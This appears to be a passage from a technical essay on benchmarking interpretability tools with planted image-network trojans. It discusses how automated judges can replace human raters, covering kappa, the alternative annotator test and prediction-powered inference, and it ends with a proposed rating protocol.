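A score can influence training without a gradient if a developer uses it to decide when to stop, which is another way of keeping the best-scoring version. *B-cosification* (2024) converts existing networks into a more interpretable form and then trains them further to recover their accuracy. It notes that with one version of the procedure, a developer could stop as soon as accuracy and interpretability metrics are high enough.

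Other researchers have looked for simpler properties to train for. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers using more than 15,000 human responses. People understood features better when the features responded to a small area of the image and when the model's broad categories matched their own. The paper recommends training for both properties. But training could confine each feature to a small area without making its meaning clearer, and a correlation across six models can't rule that out.

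A small change in the chosen property can determine whether it predicts human understanding. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examined how straight a path the optimisation takes as it builds an image. Straightness at the start of the path predicted how well people understood a unit, but straightness over the whole path did not, with a correlation of 0.02. The study suggests enforcing a property in a network and then measuring whether people understand the network better, which would test the property under the conditions in which developers would use it.

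### Keeping a score useful

One safeguard is to hold out a second judge that developers don't use while they work on a tool. If the tool's score rises with the first judge but not with the second, the gain probably comes from the first judge's errors. The second judge has to differ from the first in training data and design, as the *GLIDE* result shows. It also loses its value if developers see its scores often enough to start tuning their tools to them.

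Testing on unpublished triggers guards against tools being tuned to the known ones. A word list that happens to favour "fork", for example, won't help a tool find a new trigger. But if a judge gives higher scores to glossy pictures of any object, it will do so for new triggers too, so fresh triggers can't replace a second judge.

Both judges could still share a mistake, so some human checks remain useful. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) shows a practical way to use them. The team tuned each image generator's settings using an automated stand-in for human ratings of realism, fixed the settings, and only then asked people to compare the results. For realism, people slightly preferred the older GLIDE to the team's new model.

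Developers can also tune tools to human raters. Nichol and colleagues chose the strength of each kind of guidance by what people preferred. A developer of interpretability tools could likewise learn that raters reward realistic images and add a stronger generator. Raters would then score the tool higher even if it revealed less about the network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

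The cost of human ratings limits this kind of tuning. If a developer can afford to have people rate only five versions instead of 100, the top-rated version's expected lead over the average version shrinks by more than half, and so does the part of that lead caused by rating errors.

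## How can one show that human raters are no longer needed?

Before replacing human raters with an automated judge, a tester needs evidence that the judge answers about as well as a person would and that the success rates calculated from its answers are right. A judge can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. The percentage of answers on which the judge and people agree is the most familiar statistic, but it is weak evidence for either condition.

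### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose a weak tool produces 100 images and a person recognises the trigger in ten of them. A judge that always answers "not recognisable" agrees with the person on 90 images. A second judge accepts ten images, including five of the ten the person recognised. It also agrees with the person on 90 images (5 that both accept and 85 that both reject), although only the second judge's answers carry any information.

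Cohen's kappa separates the two:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave every answer as often as they did, but independently of the other. For the first judge, pₑ is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. For the second, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. If the person and the judge each accepted half of the images, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

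Trojan surveys are unbalanced in the same way. In the 2023 study, 29% of people's answers were right on average, so a judge that marked every answer as a failure would match 71% of the human results, and 86% on style trojans. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a dataset in which experts rated the factual consistency of machine-written summaries from 1 to 5. The majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries, so a rater who always gave a 5 would be 89% accurate.

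Kappa has no natural pass mark, so the tester has to compare it with the kappa between two people who rate the same items, just as a correlation with human scores has to be compared with its noise ceiling.

### The right order with the wrong rates

Let p be the share of triggers that people recognise with a certain tool. If the judge accepts a share a of those triggers and a share b of the others, it reports a success rate of

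b + (a − b) · p.

With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, the judge would score a tool with a true rate of 50% at 40%, one with 30% at 28%, and one that never works at 10%. All three rates are wrong, but they are in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true rates, which is good enough for choosing between tools. The judge would not have been good enough for the 2024 competition, where entrants had to beat a record of 49%, because the best of these tools would have won with human raters but lost with the judge.

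Even the ranking of the tools is reliable only if a and b are the same for every tool. Suppose the tool with a true rate of 30% uses a generator whose glossy pictures the judge accepts too often, so that a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Its reported rate is then 48%, and it ranks above the tool that does better with human raters.

In the summary ratings, the model that correlated better with the experts was further from them in how often it gave the top mark. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts', but it gave the top mark to 34% of the summaries, compared with the experts' 89%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's figure to 66%. A small Mistral model gave the top mark 97% of the time, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with the experts'.

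### More trojans instead of more raters

A measured success rate also depends on which trojans the benchmark happens to include. If T trojans are a random sample of the ones the tester cares about, and R people judge each, the variance of the average recognition rate is

σ_T² / T + σ_R² / (T · R).

The first variance, σ_T², measures how much the true recognition rate differs between trojans. The second, σ_R², measures how much individual answers about the same trojan vary. Adding raters shrinks only the second term.

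Suppose the average rate is 50% and the rates for individual trojans have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, which is plausible for a tool that does well on forks and badly on styles. Then σ_T² is about 0.12 and σ_R² about 0.13. With 12 trojans and 100 raters each, the standard error is 10.2 points. Ten times as many raters would lower it only to 10.1. With 48 trojans and ten raters each, it would be 5.3 points, from 480 answers instead of 1,200. Collecting a thousand answers from an automated judge about the same 12 trojans would likewise barely reduce the standard error.

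### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test to show whether a model is at least as good a choice as one more human rater. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, and usually 50 to 100 items.

The tester first leaves out one rater. For each item, the tester then compares how well the judge and that rater match the remaining people. If two people say "fork", the third says "comb" and the judge says "fork", the judge does better than the third rater on that item. Ties count for both sides. Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the left-out rater does, and ρ_human the share on which the rater matches them at least as well as the judge does. The judge beats this rater if

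ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

by a statistically significant amount. The tester repeats this for every rater and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

The margin ε allows the judge to be slightly worse because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, whose work is cheaper. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does better than the left-out rater 12 times, the rater does better 18 times, and they tie on the other 70. Then ρ_judge is 0.82 and ρ_human is 0.88. The standard error of the difference is about 0.055, so the test statistic is

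t = (0.06 − ε) / 0.055.

This is about −2.6 with ε = 0.2, so the judge beats the rater, but only about −0.7 with ε = 0.1, so it does not. In the real data, the models passed on almost every dataset when the margin ε was above 0.3 and failed on almost every one when it was below 0.05. A tester should therefore choose the margin before seeing any results.

Ties bring back the problem of common answers. A judge that gave every summary a 5 would tie with the left-out expert most of the time and pass. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority answer is, so that rare answers count as much as the common one. A trojan test in which most images fail would need the same correction.

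Passing also shows only that a model can replace one rater, while a tester usually wants to replace all of them. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024), in *ACORN*, had five people rate written explanations on several criteria. Replacing one person with one of the larger models mostly left the agreement within the group unchanged. But the best correlation between a model and the majority of the five people ranged from 0.54 to 0.93, depending on the criterion. Two people plus a model had a correlation of 0.83 with that majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. They advise against replacing raters completely. Their models date from 2024, but the difference between replacing one rater and replacing a whole panel doesn't depend on the model.

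### Results on images

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt. In one of the two image datasets, students had scored photographs of skin lesions, and two of the four models that accept images passed overall. All four passed on the two questions about colour but failed on asymmetry and border irregularity. If the same weakness applied to synthesised features, a model might judge the colours of a strawberry patch more reliably than the tines of a fork.

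In the other image task, which was closer to naming a trigger, people wrote down what a tangram, a figure made of simple geometric pieces, looked like to them. One person saw a "flamingo" where others saw a "ballerina" or a "kite". Only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed, and it did so with only two of the four text-embedding models the researchers used to measure the similarity between descriptions.

A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models and no longer requires the same people to rate every item, which crowdsourced surveys often can't arrange. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. The test repeats this 300 times with resampled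 items. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement in at least 95% of the repeats. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

With the best prompt for each model, 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. The outcome depended mostly on the task. Two of the five image datasets resemble parts of a trojan test:

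- CIFAR-10H asks which of ten kinds of object a small photograph shows. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, eight passed. With a Gemini model in the group, agreement stayed between 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 among people alone. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.74.
- Flickr8k-Expert asks how good a caption is for a photograph, which is similar to grading a description of a synthesised image. No model passed. Under the original test, with a margin of 0.1, only GPT-5.6 Terra did.

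CIFAR-10H also has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Newer models may pass more often, since none of those tested was among the strongest of late 2026. However, the photographs were also much easier to read than most synthesised features.

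Passing the test means nothing when human raters hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on style trojans may well be lower than that, since people recognised them barely more often than chance. A judge could therefore pass the test on style trojans just because the human answers were close to noise.

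### Correcting many automated scores with a few human ones

A judge with a known error can still be useful if the tester corrects for the error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for this. The judge scores N items that people have not labelled, and n items that they have. Let f be the judge's score for an item and Y the human label, which is 1 if the person recognised the trigger and 0 if not. The estimated success rate is

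(average of f over the N items) − (average of f − Y over the n items).

The second average measures how much the judge overstates or understates the rate. Suppose the judge averages 0.42 on the unlabelled images and 0.44 on the labelled ones, where people average 0.52. The judge is 0.08 too low on the labelled images, so the corrected estimate is 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

The standard error is

√(σ²_{f−Y} / n + σ²_f / N),

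where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the judge's errors and σ²_f the variance of its scores. With 5,000 automated scores of variance 0.20, and 200 human labels on which the judge's errors have a variance of 0.10, this is

√(0.10/200 + 0.20/5,000) ≈ 0.023.

The 200 labels alone, with a variance of 0.25, would give

√(0.25/200) ≈ 0.035.

The tester would need about 460 human labels to reach a standard error of 0.023 without the judge. More automated scores would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error to 0.022. The remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, and only more human labels or a better judge can reduce it.

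A bad judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the scores in this example had nothing to do with people's answers, the variance of the errors would be 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 and the standard error 0.048, which is worse than ignoring the judge. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying every f in the estimate by a weight λ, which the program chooses from the data. At λ = 0 only the human labels count, and at λ = 1 the result is the original estimate. The most precise choice is

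λ = cov(f, Y) / ((1 + n/N) · σ²_f),

where cov(f, Y) is the covariance between the judge's scores and the human labels. In the example with the useful judge, the covariance is 0.175 and λ is about 0.84.

A trojan test can easily violate the method's conditions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. A tester who adjusts the prompt until the judge's predictions fit the 200 labels therefore needs new labels for the correction.

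The basic formula also assumes that the items are independent draws from the same population, and ten images of one trojan are not independent. If the results for two images of the same trojan have a correlation of 0.5, then 200 labels from 20 trojans are worth only

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36

independent ones.

Finally, the method treats the human labels as correct. This is reasonable when measuring what people recognise, but not when raters are grading descriptions against an answer key. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers mislabelled about 13% of images even for clear concepts like "lizard". If raters wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected descriptions at that rate, a true success rate of 10% would be measured as about 20%, and the correction would move the judge's estimate towards 20%.

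### A protocol for a trojan benchmark

The protocol below is one way to combine the two methods for trojan tests. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are examples.

The tester plants 200 new trojans of each type (patch, style and natural feature) and keeps the triggers secret. For each trojan, the tool's ten images form a single question with eight options, so each trojan counts once. The tester picks 100 trojans of each type at random for people to label. Calderon and colleagues found that a margin of 0.1, the margin for crowdworkers, usually requires 100 to 150 items. Three people answer all 300 questions, with different people for each tool, as in the 2023 surveys. The tester fixes the judge's model and prompt in advance, and the judge answers all 600 questions under the same rules.

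The tester then analyses each type separately, since a judge that recognises objects may fail to recognise styles. If the raters' agreement on a type is below 0.2, there is no basis for replacing them on that type. Otherwise the tester runs the alternative annotator test with a margin of 0.1, weights the items to offset common answers, and corrects for all the comparisons together. The judge might pass on patches and natural features but fail on styles, in which case people would continue to rate the style trojans.

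Where the judge passes, prediction-powered inference can estimate the tool's success rate. With the variances from the earlier example and the best λ, 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled trojans of one type give about the same precision as 144 labelled ones. Raising the number of unlabelled trojans to 400 makes this about 196. The gain is modest because trojans are scarcer than ratings. The image network with the fork trojan held only 16, counting the four secret ones, so 600 trojans would take 38 such networks. People can label every trojan in a benchmark of twelve.

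To compare two tools, the tester can apply the same formula to the difference between their scores on each trojan. The tester should also compare the corrections. Suppose the judge overstates one tool's rate by 2 points and another's by 17. With 100 labels each, the standard error of that 15-point gap is about 4.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Both corrected rates are still valid because each tool has its own human labels. But the tester should not trust the judge's uncorrected score for a third tool, and should have people label a sample of its output too.

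The judge should be checked again when the judge model or its prompt changes, when there is a new type of trojan or a tool that produces a different kind of image, and after a period in which developers have tuned their tools to the judge's scores. Each check needs newly planted trojans and new human answers. If the judge fails, or if λ falls close to zero, people should take over the ratings for that type until another judge passes. A failure doesn't prove that the judge is worse than a person, since there may have been too few items to tell, but it leaves the tester with no evidence for leaving people out.

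For a single tool, all this may not be worth the trouble. At the two-choice study's price of seven cents an answer, three people could label all 600 trojans for $126, and cheaper ways of collecting ratings might lower that further. Using the judge saves half of that if people still label 300 trojans for every tool. It saves much more if a developer has the judge rank a hundred versions of one tool and pays people to label only the output of the top few.
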